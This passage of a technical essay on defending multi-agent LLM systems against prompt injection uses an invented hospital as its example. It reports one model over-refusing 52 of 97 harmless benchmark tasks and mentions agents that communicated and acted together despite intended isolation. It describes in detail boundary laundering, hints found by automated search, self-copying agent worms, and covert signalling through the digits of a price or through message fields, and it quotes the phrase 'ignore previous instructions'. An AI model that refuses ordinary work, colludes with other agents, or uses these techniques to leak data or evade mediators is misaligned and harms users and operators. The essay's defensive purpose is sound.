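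The other two cases involved no attacker, so they are examples of contamination. In one, a travel app asked vaguely for personal information, and VanillaGPT gave it the details of a heart operation that the user had earlier told a medical app about. IsolateGPT asked the user for permission first, and the user declined. In the other, a fiction-writing app instructed the model to be as imaginative as possible, and VanillaGPT then answered a question about fatigue and pain partly as a story. IsolateGPT ran only the symptom checker and gave a plain answer.

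Isolation did not reduce the share of test tasks with correct final answers, but it took longer. The extra time was under 30% for 75.73% of queries. It grew with the number of apps, because the hub plans once and each spoke plans again:

| Type of query | VanillaGPT, seconds | IsolateGPT, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No apps | 19.5 | 21.4 |
| One app | 32.0 | 39.2 |
| Several apps | 30.3 | 65.3 |
| Apps that work together | 24.7 | 49.3 |

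On a sample of the queries, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run. Newer models are faster and cheaper, so the measured times are out of date, but the system still has to repeat its planning. The researchers had the system grant permissions automatically during these measurements, so they exclude the time a person would spend reading permission dialogs.

Wu and colleagues' design would keep a hijacked purchasing controller away from the hospital's patient records. It would not stop an email from hijacking that controller, because they did not try to stop attacks inside a single app.

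### What later work found in IsolateGPT

In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) returned to the two taxi apps and got past the isolation in three ways. First, the planner trusted each app's description of itself, so it left out the rival app when the malicious app's description instructed it to. The other two attacks used the hub, which passed each app's raw output to a model that chose the next step. In the second, the malicious app returned instructions instead of a fare, and the model reported an inflated fare for the rival. In the third, a different output made the model stop early and show no fare. The processes stayed separate throughout, but the hub put text from all of them into one model's context.

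Li and colleagues also criticise the dependence on user approval, because people tire of dialogs in tasks with many steps. Security also depends on exactly what the user approves. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares two ways for a user to approve an agent's reply to an email. If the approval covers the next use of the "send" tool, whatever the content, an instruction hidden in the email can make the agent use that approval to send out private data instead of the reply. If the approval covers only the exact reply, the agent can send nothing else. Even then, an attacker who can time the agent's messages may learn whether the private data matches the approved text.

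IsolateGPT lets a user approve all exchanges between two apps for a session or permanently, which resembles the weaker arrangement, but it still asks about irreversible actions every time. The hospital's delegation rule is closer to the stronger arrangement because it covers only approved orders at the loading dock.

Li and colleagues' own system, ACE, writes the plan before any app can influence it. One model drafts the steps from the user's request alone, without knowing which apps exist. A later stage matches each step to an installed app, judging every app separately so that no app can make another look worse, and a program checks that the resulting information flows follow the rules. ACE stopped all the InjecAgent attacks and the three new ones. However, it handles only one self-contained request at a time and does not yet support conversations.

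### The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

Writing the plan first also solves part of the problem that Wu and colleagues left aside, an attack inside a single agent. Simon Willison proposed the *dual-model pattern* in 2023. A privileged model sees only trusted instructions and decides what to do. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. In the hospital, the privileged model could turn the stores manager's standing instruction into a short program:

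```
email = read_next_supplier_email()
order, dock, time = quarantined_model("Extract these", email)
if approved(order) and permitted(dock, time):
    send_delivery_notice(order, dock, time)
```

A hidden line in the email may alter the quarantined model's output, but that output can contain only an order number, a dock and a time. The hidden line can't add a step that pays an invoice, because the program was complete before anyone opened the email.

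*CaMeL* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) builds on this pattern. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the privileged model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls. The interpreter tags every value and checks the tags against written policies before each tool call. This is a form of label tracking, which systems such as FIDES also use. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which the quarantined model extracts the sender's address from an email. A hidden instruction can't alter the subject or body of the agent's message, but the address keeps its "untrusted" tag, so a policy could still refuse to send anything there.

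Dongol finds that an agent without tags can leak private data through the quarantined model's answer, and that an agent with tags does not. The answer can depend on everything in the question, including any private data that the plan passes along with the email. An attacker who controls the answer can hide that data in it, and the plan may later send the answer out. In the hospital, the same weakness would appear if the plan gave the quarantined model a list of other suppliers' prices to compare with the email.

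CaMeL still can't tell whether the delivery time is true, so the hospital continues to need its limit on permitted hours.

*ToolFence* (2026) compared CaMeL with several other defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks and attacks, and found CaMeL significantly slower than those that only adjust the prompt or filter the input. This is mainly because CaMeL has its model write a whole program where an ordinary agent would only name a tool.

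A simpler option is to remove tools permanently before the agent reads anything untrusted. Dongol proves, under stated assumptions about the attack, that this "fence" stops injected tool calls from leaking anything the plan would not have revealed anyway. If the fence comes even just after the first untrusted text, the agent may already have sent out whatever private data it held. A fence suits an agent that summarises suppliers' catalogues for staff. But the purchasing controller has to send a delivery notice after reading the email, so removing the tool that sends it would also stop genuine deliveries.

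### Protected controllers that talk to each other

A hospital that ran each of its controllers under CaMeL could still have an insecure system. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built three CaMeL agents on GPT-5.2: one to query a database, one to send notifications, and an orchestrator to divide the task between them. They asked the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

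The database agent and the orchestrator both correctly handled the planted text as data. The orchestrator then inserted the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie. Because the notification agent treats the orchestrator as its user, its privileged model read the whole sentence as a trusted instruction, added a step to its plan and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering* and argue that it is the normal case, because under a mild assumption about what agents can ask of one another, any such system with a source of untrusted data loses the guarantee that its agents have individually.

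Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for outside values and their tags, which the receiving agent's privileged model never reads. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Because the last two figures are so close, the evidence for the second channel comes mainly from the attack the researchers constructed. Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer tasks, although the loss was modest with the strongest of the five models they tried.

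The hospital's building controller should receive the supplier's name as a value in a field, never inside a sentence that it reads as a request. Otherwise, a firm could give the controller an instruction by registering under a name that contains one.

### When nobody can plan the conversation

The main objection to these designs is that some tasks can't be planned in advance. Suppose the supplier replies that its lorry is too tall for the dock and offers either two smaller lorries or a delivery to the side entrance the next day. The hospital's next step depends on this offer, but the privileged model isn't allowed to read it because it comes from an outsider. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) states that the dual-model pattern has no solution for tasks in which untrusted data specifies the actions to take. This problem arises at every turn when two agents bargain in free text.

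The plan can include the possible responses. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that under CaMeL, untrusted data may select among existing branches but can't create new ones. The hospital's plan could allow purchasing to accept the offer, refuse it, propose another time from a fixed list, or pass it to a member of staff. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes a variant that writes one line of the plan per turn and stores each result in a variable for later use. This variant can adapt during the task, but it keeps the two models separate, so the planning model still can't produce an answer to an offer it hasn't read. A language-converter firewall instead turns the free text into fixed fields before the controller reads it.

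These replies work where the hospital can list the possible moves beforehand, as it can for delivery times. They don't cover open negotiation, in which the other side may propose something that isn't on the list. Even with a fixed list, a dishonest supplier can choose which branch the plan takes, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* acknowledges that attackers can still manipulate the data within a plan. The hospital could let purchasing agree on times automatically and have a person decide on any offer of a different entrance.

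### Comparison with MILS

Multiple Independent Levels of Security, or MILS, is an older architecture for defence and other high-risk systems, and it grew out of Rushby's separation kernel. It puts each component in its own partition and allows information to flow only within a security domain or through a trustworthy monitor, such as a guard that checks messages or a device that encrypts them. The monitor has to meet four conditions:

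- no component can go around it,
- it checks every message,
- nobody can alter it without authority,
- it is small and simple enough for experts to evaluate.

IsolateGPT's operators come close to this standard, but its hub as a whole does not, because a language model in the hub makes the plan, and no one can evaluate a language model the way they would a short program. Li and colleagues' attacks went through that model. CaMeL's interpreter fits the standard better because it is ordinary software and checks each tool call.

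MILS also assumes that engineers can evaluate components separately and then trust the combination. Peters-Gill and colleagues' three agents show how this assumption fails when the connections between components have no guard. Each agent met its own requirement, but nothing between the orchestrator and the notification agent checked whether outside text was about to be treated as an instruction.

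A MILS system can contain untrusted components, so the hospital could treat every controller as untrusted and use the mediator as the guard between them. Engineers can also prove properties of a separation kernel, which is far harder to do for a language model. But the kernel can't separate two pieces of text inside one model's context.

### Choosing a design

| Design | What it isolates | What it assumes | What it costs |
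|---|---|---|---|
| One sandbox around the whole agent | The host computer | Everyone and everything inside may share data | Little, but users and skills inside remain exposed to each other |
| IsolateGPT | Each app's process, context and memory | Honest app descriptions, and users who refuse suspicious requests | Under 30% more time for 75.73% of queries, 1.85 times the running cost, and frequent dialogs |
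| ACE | The plan from the apps, and the apps from each other | A complete request at the start | Extra planning stages, and no conversations |
| Early fence | Dangerous tools from untrusted text | The agent won't need those tools afterwards | Any task that has to act on what it has read |
| Dual-model pattern | The planning model from untrusted text | Known steps | Tasks whose steps depend on the text, and possible leaks through the answers |
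| CaMeL | The same, with tags on every value | Known steps and well-written policies | Slower work, and the effort of writing policies |
| Multi-CaMeL | The same, across a hierarchy of agents | Every agent keeps instructions and outside values in separate channels | Some tasks that agents would otherwise complete |
| MILS | Each partition's memory and devices | A correct kernel, correct guards and known flows | Expert evaluation of every trusted part, and no separation within a model's context |

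The hospital can combine several of these measures. Each of its three controllers should have its own process, memory, credentials and network limits, because ordinary operating-system tools provide most of this separation and the separation doesn't depend on how a model behaves. The purchasing controller also needs CaMeL, since it is the only one that reads strangers' email and has to act on it. The building controller can do without CaMeL if it receives only messages made of fixed fields that the mediator has checked.

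## Translating messages between domains

Armed forces and intelligence agencies keep their secret networks separate from their ordinary ones, but some information has to pass between them. They connect the networks through a *cross-domain guard*, a device that inspects each item and lets through only what a written policy permits. A typical guard runs a separate physical or virtual machine for each network. Its software examines whatever leaves the more secret network and rejects anything classified too highly for the other. Where information only needs to move to the secret network, engineers can install a one-way link, which has no return path.

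A simple guard might scan for viruses and compare each item with a list of permitted ones. A more elaborate one applies several content filters and then has a person read, redact and approve the document. Prose often needs human review because a program can check that a map reference lies in a permitted area but can't tell whether a paragraph gives away an informant.

The invented hospital has the same problem. Suppliers write emails in prose, the building controller accepts only the fixed fields of a delivery notice, and nobody wants to pay a clerk to retype every email. The hospital needs a *translator*, a component that converts a message from one domain into the form another domain accepts. A language model can do this, but a hostile email can fool it.

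### The language-converter firewall

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model translates messages and an ordinary program checks the translation. The system is designed for a personal assistant that arranges travel, insurance or a house purchase by talking to companies' AI agents. The assistant reads a form that the *language-converter firewall* has filled in, never the agents' original messages.

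Each kind of task has its own protocol,

L = (K, V, T),

where K is a finite set of permitted keys (the names of the fields), V gives each key either a list of allowed values or a type, and T sets the constraints on those types. The protocol has no key for a general message or request. Its values come in four kinds.

| Kind of value | What the program accepts | Example from travel |
|---|---|---|
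| Enumerated | One item from a fixed list | Room type: standard, superior, deluxe, suite or other |
| Typed | A number, date or yes/no answer, sometimes within a range | Star rating: a whole number from 1 to 5 |
| Composite | Typed parts in a fixed pattern | Dates of stay: one date "to" another |
| String | Text, which the program replaces with an identifier | Name of a hotel |

In one worked example, a travel company's agent recommends two Berlin hotels for 15 to 18 March. It adds that many employers have special rates, and asks for the name of the user's employer and the user's usual travel budget. The firewall handles the message in three steps:

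1. A model reads the message and the protocol, and fills in the fields. It also invents three fields of its own, for the employer's name, a note about company rates and the promised savings.
2. A program checks every field. It keeps the rating of 4, which is a whole number from 1 to 5, and the dates, which are both valid. It drops the three invented fields because their keys are not in K.
3. The program replaces the hotels' names with "hotel_1" and "hotel_2" and keeps a record of the originals. When the assistant replies that it wants hotel_1, the program puts the real name back into the outgoing message.

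The translation keeps the question about the budget as a plain "yes" in a field for budget confirmation, because the protocol allows companies to ask for that. A company's agent can still ask for anything the protocol has a field for.

The identifiers resemble a version of the dual-model pattern in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), where the privileged model handles results by reference, without access to their content. A hotel registered under the name "ignore previous instructions" would reach the assistant as hotel_3. But without the name, the assistant also loses useful information, such as the fact that the user hated this hotel last year. The hospital can avoid most of that loss by using numbers from its own list of suppliers. The building controller then receives "supplier 17", and staff see the name in the door log.

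A model drafted the protocols, which have between 112 and 217 keys, from harmless conversations involving two invented users in each domain. Abdelnabi and colleagues left out attacks because a request for a full medical history might lead the model to add a key for it. The hospital's delivery notice has so few fields that staff can write its protocol by hand.

### Why a fooled translator can't pass on an instruction

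The converting model reads hostile text, so the safest assumption is that an attacker controls its output completely. Call that output c, the checking program P, and the set of all messages the protocol allows M. The assistant receives P(c), and for every possible c,

P(c) ∈ M.

If no message in M contains text that an outsider wrote, no injected text can reach the assistant, however badly the model behaves. This guarantee depends on the protocol and the program. The program's main routine is only 30 lines long, so an expert can read all of it, as the designers of older guards required.

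The program catches foreign text that the model lets through, but not wrong values, although Abdelnabi and colleagues also claim that it catches any error or manipulation. If a hostile message leads the model to record a price of 89 euros for a room that costs 145, the program passes the price on because it is a valid number. In the hospital, a manipulated translator could change a delivery from 6.30 to 7.30 in the same way. If suppliers filled in a web form with the same fields, this step would not need a model. Abdelnabi and colleagues kept one because agents write dates and prices in too many ways for a fixed set of rules to recognise.

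Numbers also need limits, because a long list of them can spell out text. In the standard character code, for example, 72, 101, 108, 112 spells "Help". *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) therefore caps the length of any list. It allows only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes/no values and choices from a fixed list to reach the model that acts. Each number also needs a range, because a single number with unlimited digits could encode text too.

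One of their test systems is a shopping agent that must consider customer reviews, which anyone can write. A quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The shopping agent sees only the median scores and the number of reviews. These numbers cannot carry an instruction hidden in a review, and a single extreme score barely changes the median when there are many reviews. The success rate of injection attacks fell to zero in this system and in two others, which schedule meetings and repair software. However, Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading content from their claim, so a seller who posts fifty false reviews could still win the sale.

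### Coarsening what goes out

Language models often disclose more than a task requires, even when nobody presses them. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore add a *data-abstraction firewall* between the user's records and the assistant. A model rewrites each record according to rules for the task, so the assistant never receives the details the rules remove. When the task is planning a family holiday, the model changes a street address to "Paris area" and replaces medical check-ups on 10 and 12 June with "not available" on those days. It keeps a strawberry allergy, because restaurants need to know about it, and removes passport numbers.

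This firewall receives only the record and the rules, not the conversation or even the assistant's query, so a company's agent has no way to influence it. A filter on the assistant's outgoing messages would be easier to influence, because the company's agent would have helped shape those messages.

However, no program checks the rewritten record. If the model leaves in a house number, the assistant receives it, so this protection depends on a model being right in a way that the protection against injected text does not. Abdelnabi and colleagues also assume that nobody has tampered with the user's records. A hospital could not assume that of a patient's file containing letters and forms from outside. They also acknowledge that several vague facts, such as a region, a family's make-up, a rare allergy and the need for a wheelchair, can identify someone when combined.

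The hospital's daily heating notice already simplifies the admissions list in this way. An ordinary program can write the notice because each ward has only two possible values.

### The ConVerse test

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) presents a benchmark of conversations between a user's assistant and a company's agent. It covers travel, real estate and insurance, with four invented users in each. Of its 864 attacks, 611 are meant to obtain private information and 253 to cause an action or choice that the user doesn't want. The company's agent works the attack into the conversation while doing its ordinary job. In one attack, an estate agent's AI tries to persuade the assistant to cancel a fertility appointment by saying that this would make house-hunting less stressful.

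Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues used this benchmark to test their firewalls with four 2025 models. They published results in all three domains for three of the models, but only in travel for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the attack success rate without firewalls, then with both.

| Model | Privacy attacks | Security attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.68% → 10.20% | 60.39% → 3.42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.89% → 16.77% | 10.66% → 4.19% |
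| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.91% → 10.18% | 23.87% → 1.02% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (travel only) | 67.16% → 9.18% | 32.58% → 2.33% |

In each run the same model played the assistant, the company's agent and the user's computer. GPT-5's high rates without firewalls may therefore partly reflect its skill as an attacker.

Claude Sonnet 4 has the weakest privacy result. Its rate with firewalls was only 7.25% in travel, so it must have done considerably worse in insurance and real estate. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that the line between necessary and private information is harder to draw there. That difficulty doesn't explain why GPT-5 did better across the same domains.

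To see what each firewall contributed, they repeated the travel tests on GPT-5 with one firewall at a time.

| Protection | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.51% | 55.32% |
| Data abstraction only | 29.33% | 30.77% |
| Language conversion only | 20.67% | 1.09% |
| Both | 7.77% | 3.26% |

Language conversion provides nearly all the protection against security attacks. The attack success rate rose from 1.09% to 3.26% when data abstraction was added, but that is about two more successes in some 90 attacks, too few to show that the combination does harm. Language conversion also stops many privacy attacks, because a company's agent can't request a list of prescriptions if the protocol has no field for one. Data abstraction then removes details that the assistant might have included without being asked.

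The firewalls also stopped more privacy attacks than withholding whole items did. Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted AirGapAgent, an earlier defence in which a model passes each piece of data in full if it is relevant to the task and blocks it otherwise. With GPT-5 in travel, 67.3% of privacy attacks succeeded against AirGapAgent and 5.5% against the two firewalls. For information that the task needed in some form, the rates were 76.2% and 23.8%. The comparison favoured the firewalls because it used the two users whose conversations had supplied their rules. This advantage was probably small, since GPT-5's rate in the main travel test was 6.36% for those two users and 9.09% for two others.

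The firewalls did little harm to usefulness. In the privacy tests across all domains, the average rating of GPT-5's plans rose from 7.99 to 8.35 out of 10, but the share of required parts it completed fell from 96.55% to 91.49%. Each firewall adds one short model call per turn.

The tests did not include attacks designed to get past the firewalls. The company's agent could react to the assistant's replies over several turns, but its instructions were to drop an attempt after a few turns if the assistant resisted. Claude Sonnet 4 generated the attacks, and Gomaa and colleagues checked them by hand. They did not use human attackers or search automatically for stronger attacks. The rules for data abstraction also came partly from a sample of the benchmark's own attacks. An attacker who knew the protocol would concentrate on choosing harmful values that it allows, and the success rates above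 don't measure how well that would work. These limits don't affect the guarantee about injected text, which doesn't rest on the tests.

### Valid messages that still mislead

Abdelnabi and colleagues examined every attack that got past both firewalls. About three-quarters of these security failures were valid items that steered the user's choice, mostly in insurance. The company's agent offered a real product or an optional extra in the correct format, and the assistant accepted it although the user didn't need it. The checking program can establish that an offer for extra cover is well formed, but not whose interests it serves.

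The other quarter were the assistant's own mistakes. One user asked it to tell a manager about some days of absence, and it also mentioned the holiday plans, although no message from the company had prompted it to.

Overly detailed fields caused nearly all the remaining privacy failures. The assistant disclosed "rock climbing and scuba diving" when "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough for the insurer. In other cases, the rules correctly allowed a field for recent insurance claims, but its record included free text listing the equipment and the amounts. Changing the field to the number of claims would have removed those details.

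Abdelnabi and colleagues exclude false values from the threats their system defends against. A company's agent can invent a price or a rating, and the program will accept it if it has the right type and range. They concede that the firewall may make this worse, because it removes pushy language that might have aroused suspicion. Such language would help an assistant only if it could notice it without being persuaded by it. They note that markets have long dealt with fraud through booking confirmations, legal liability and reputation. They also suggest that an assistant could compare figures with a trusted source or flag implausible ones, such as a five-star hotel in central Paris for 30 euros.

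Such remedies suit purchases that a customer can cancel or dispute later. An unlocked door lets a thief in at once.

### Checking a false delivery notice

Suppose the thief's email announces a delivery for order 4127 at dock 2 on Tuesday at 6.30. The translator copies the details correctly, and the checking program confirms that the dock, date and time are permitted. The building controller receives a notice without the odd return address or clumsy wording that might have made a person hesitate.

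The mediator can catch many such notices by comparing them with an order book that the sender can't alter. Before it passes a notice on, it checks that:

- a member of staff approved the order before the email arrived,
- the order is still open, and no earlier notice has used it,
- the date falls within the delivery period agreed with the supplier,
- the dock is the one assigned to that order.

An invented order number now fails the check, but the check works only if the order book is independent of the purchasing controller. If a hijacked controller could approve orders, it could create order 4127 and then report it as delivered. Staff therefore need to approve orders through a login that the controller doesn't have, and the mediator must read the approvals directly, not through the controller.

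A thief who finds a real order number on a discarded packing slip can still pass all four checks by choosing a plausible time. The hospital can make this harder by sending a confirmation request to the address recorded with the order rather than to any address in the new email. A porter can also check the lorry's papers before anyone opens the inner door.

Checking a notice against the order book doesn't help when a genuine supplier proposes a delivery time that suits its own round but delays everyone else's, because nothing in the notice is false. The hospital needs a rule for allocating times, just as the insurance customer needed an assistant that kept to the user's stated needs.

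### Short messages in free text

Some work doesn't fit into message fields. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect their method to be weaker for programming and other open-ended tasks, because more of the content would have to be sent as free text. One alternative is to allow free text but limit its length.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) divides the work much as the dual-model pattern does, between an Explore Agent that reads untrusted material and a Safe Agent that acts. The Explore Agent tracks the Safe Agent's progress and may send it a hint about the next step. In the software tests, the hint could be up to 100 characters long. Because both models already have the Safe Agent's history, the hint needs to contain only the information the Safe Agent lacks.

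Twin Agent was tested on software repairs, where the untrusted material was the user's bug report. With GPT-5.2 and no communication between the models, the system completed none of the repairs. With hints, it completed 62.5%, about the same as an undefended agent. A fixed set of injected instructions succeeded 97.0% of the time against the undefended agent and never against Twin Agent.

Hu and colleagues then attacked their own design. They used an automatic search to find hints that might persuade the Safe Agent to delete a file or write a secret code into one, and planted an instruction in the bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy the hint word for word. The Explore Agent obeyed every time they tested it alone. A detector blocked many of the hints, but at least one got through in 57 of the 232 tasks, and in 11 tasks (4.7%) the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action. When they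 reran each of those 11 attacks five times, none worked again. Success was therefore partly luck, but a real attacker can also try more than once.

When Hu and colleagues raised the limit on hint length from 50 to 200 characters, the system completed more repairs, but planted hints also succeeded more often. They offer no formal guarantee. Short hints can carry an injected sentence to the acting model, which typed fields prevent, so their safety depends on the detector and on the model's resistance to persuasion.

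### Counting what a delivery notice can carry

A message made of fixed fields can still carry hidden information if its sender chooses the values to form a code. Unlike free text, though, it has a capacity that a designer can work out exactly. Suppose the hospital has 4 docks, accepts notices for 32 days ahead, divides each morning into 16 time slots and deals with 64 suppliers, each with one open order (all illustrative figures). The order number then amounts to a choice of supplier, and the number of possible notices is

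4 × 32 × 16 × 64 = 2² × 2⁵ × 2⁴ × 2⁶ = 2¹⁷ = 131,072.

A sender who can choose freely among the possible notices can pass up to 17 bits of information with each one. That is enough for the four-digit PIN of the hospital's payment card, which has 10,000 possible values. A hijacked purchasing controller could send the PIN in one notice to anyone who can read the door schedule and knows the code. A 100-character hint can carry far more, about 475 bits even if it uses only lower-case letters and spaces.

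The hospital can reduce the capacity by offering fewer choices. With 1 dock, 8 days and 4 time slots, the number becomes

1 × 8 × 4 × 64 = 2¹¹ = 2,048,

or 11 bits. One notice can no longer carry the PIN, but two can. Narrower fields also make the system less convenient, because a supplier who could have come at 6.45 may have to wait for the next slot.

Checking notices against the order book reduces the capacity further. If every notice must match a real order with a fixed dock and delivery day, the sender can choose only one of 4 time slots, which conveys 2 bits per order.

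The order in which notices arrive adds to this, since eight notices can arrive in 8! = 40,320 sequences, enough to encode about 15 bits. Timing can add almost 6 bits per notice if the receiver can see the minute within an hour at which it arrived. The mediator can remove both signals by holding the day's notices and releasing them together at a fixed hour, sorted by order number. Urgent deliveries would then need a separate route with a person's approval. Batching does not remove timing signals that pass through services the controllers share.

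### One value, one spelling

Ko and colleagues' purchasing agent secretly signalled to another firm's stock-keeping agent by choosing between 12.45 and 12.450. A mediator can *normalise* the value by reading it as a number and writing it out with two decimal places. Both versions then become 12.45, which removes the hidden bit. The mediator should also remove other free choices by putting the fields in a fixed order and making spacing and capital letters consistent.

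Normalising does not stop an agent from choosing between 12.45 and 12.46, because those are different prices. A change of 0.01 may cost the sender almost nothing, and if the agent can use any of ten neighbouring prices, the last digit carries about 3.3 bits. Rounding to whole units would remove most of that signal but make the invoices wrong.

If the mediator has a price list agreed by the two firms, it can refuse any other figure, just as the hospital refuses a delivery without an order. If the stock-keeping agent doesn't need the price, the message should leave it out. Ko and colleagues point out that neither firm's auditor can see both the pattern in the prices and the rise in stock levels, so the auditors are unlikely to find the signal afterwards.

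## Checking the components that domains share

A mediator can check only the messages that reach it. The hospital's purchasing and building controllers could also affect each other through a shared memory store, supplier list or language model provider, or through a server that slows down when one of them is busy. None of these routes appears in the table of permitted flows. The hospital has to find out what its domains share before it can close them.

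### Taking the inventory

Richard Kemmerer described a way to check the components that ordinary programs share in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983). He listed the resources that several processes share and marked which operations can change each one and which can read it. One process can signal to another if it can change some property of a resource and the other can detect the change. The property may be as minor as whether a file is locked.

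The method also works for AI controllers, one pair of domains at a time:

1. List the pairs. With n domains there are n(n − 1)/2 of them, so the hospital has three, and a firm with ten domains has 45.
2. For each pair, list every component that both domains use, including services run by outside companies. Invoices and login records often reveal some that the design documents leave out.
3. For each component, record which domain can write to it, read from it or slow it down.
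4. Decide whether to split the component, make it read-only or monitor it.

Write W(i, c) = 1 if domain i can change component c, and R(j, c) = 1 if domain j can detect the change. The component gives i a route to j when

W(i, c) × R(j, c) = 1.

Slowing a component down counts as changing it, and noticing the delay counts as detecting the change.

Splitting is the safest choice, and it suits components whose contents the domains have no reason to share. If both domains need the same facts, a read-only copy works, provided that someone other than the two controllers maintains it. Monitoring leaves the route open, so it is for components that the hospital can neither split nor make read-only. The inventory for the purchasing and building controllers might begin like this:

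| Component | Who can change it or slow it down | Who can detect that | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory store | Both controllers | Both | Split |
| Supplier list | Purchasing | Both | Read-only, with changes made by staff |
| Tool descriptions | The tools' makers | Both | Read-only, in a version that staff have approved |
| Language model | Its maker, and anyone who fine-tunes it | Both | Read-only, with no joint fine-tuning |
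| Account with the model's provider | Both, by using up its quota | Both, through delays | Split |
| Mediator | Both, by sending many messages | Both, through delays | Monitor, with a message limit for each domain |

The list should include services that nobody thinks of as communication channels. In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents communicated and acted together even though OpenAI meant to keep them isolated.

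### The Jeep's two networks

A component that connects to both sides of a boundary can defeat the separation, even if its designers gave it only a minor role. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015), Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed this on a Jeep Cherokee. The car's entertainment unit, which played the radio, was connected to both the mobile phone network and the network that carried messages for the engine, brakes and steering.

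The unit's main computer could not send messages directly on the driving network, but a second chip in the same unit could, and the main computer could replace that chip's software. Miller and Valasek took over the main computer remotely and used the chip to interfere with the transmission and the brakes. Fiat Chrysler, the manufacturer, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles.

An inventory has to record both what a component does in normal use and what it could do after an attacker has changed its software. Suppose the hospital buys a wall display that shows porters the day's deliveries and the state of each door. The display only needs to read from the delivery and door systems. If its installer gives it an administrator's account on the door system, a thief who takes over the display can open the doors, and no rule about the controllers' messages applies. The hospital should give the display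 a read-only account, and the door system should enforce that limit.

### Orchestrators and message chains

If the hospital added an orchestrator to divide tasks among its controllers, the orchestrator would receive text from the purchasing controller and send instructions to the building controller. That would make it the most dangerous kind of shared component, like the hub in IsolateGPT.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied how an attack spreads along a chain of agents. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page containing a hidden instruction, and each agent that obeyed the instruction also copied it into its message to the next. One agent ignoring the instruction stopped the spread if each agent saw only part of the message history, but not if every agent saw all of it. Attacks succeeded about 20% less often with partial histories, and an instruction that did not copy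 itself rarely got past the second agent in that arrangement.

Lee and Tiwari used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, so their success rates are out of date. Their comparison of the two may matter more for current models. GPT-4o ignored the hidden instruction more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but when it complied, it carried out the attack more accurately.

Peters-Gill and colleagues give newer figures for individual models. In their benchmark, an orchestrator passes work to between two and four specialised agents. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration.

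| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that got past CaMeL on the individual agents were cases of boundary laundering. The two strongest models resisted nearly all attacks without structural protection. Claude Fable 5's result is hard to interpret, however, because it refused 52 of the benchmark's 97 harmless tasks. It may have associated the setting with attacks.

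Even GPT-5.5's result of zero is weak evidence that a hospital could do without structural protection, because nobody adapted the attacks to that model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Competitors still made the model perform 13 of the 37 forbidden behaviours at least once.

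The attacker's goal also affects how often an injection succeeds. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared injections with a fixed goal to ones that asked for something close to the user's own task, but wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol followed 0.8% of the fixed-goal injections on the first try and 13.7% of those close to the task, which rose to 32.4% when the attacker had three tries. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 0.7%, 3.4% and 7.5%. The tests used single agents, but they are relevant to the hospital because a thief there needs only to change the hour on a delivery notice.

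Digital signatures on messages between agents give less protection than they appear to, because an honest agent that obeys a hidden instruction will still sign the resulting message correctly. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested attacks on a six-agent system that analyses financial documents, using models from 2024. When agents signed their messages and attached a record of where the content came from, the success rate of attacks between agents fell from 31% to 2.8%. This improvement probably depends on how the test attacks entered the system.

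Message chains can also cause contamination without an attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw agents return data for the wrong period or machine when they couldn't find what was requested. The calling agent had fixed its plan in advance, and it used the substitute without detecting the mismatch. In the hospital, an orchestrator might ask purchasing for Tuesday's deliveries, receive Wednesday's, and have the building controller unlock the door on the wrong day. An ordinary program can prevent this by comparing the date in the reply with the date in the request.

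### Spread without an orchestrator

Agents can infect one another through chat channels and shared extensions, even without an orchestrator connecting them. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-copying attack on the OpenClaw assistant. In 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, the agent stored the malicious text, acted on it and passed it on. The rate ranged from 40% for the most resistant model to 84% for the least resistant. In all of a further 90 trials, the text was still in the agent's settings after five restarts.

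Some agents blocked the harmful action but still passed the text on to others. A hospital that watched only for harmful actions would miss these agents.

Whether such an attack keeps spreading depends on

r = k × p,

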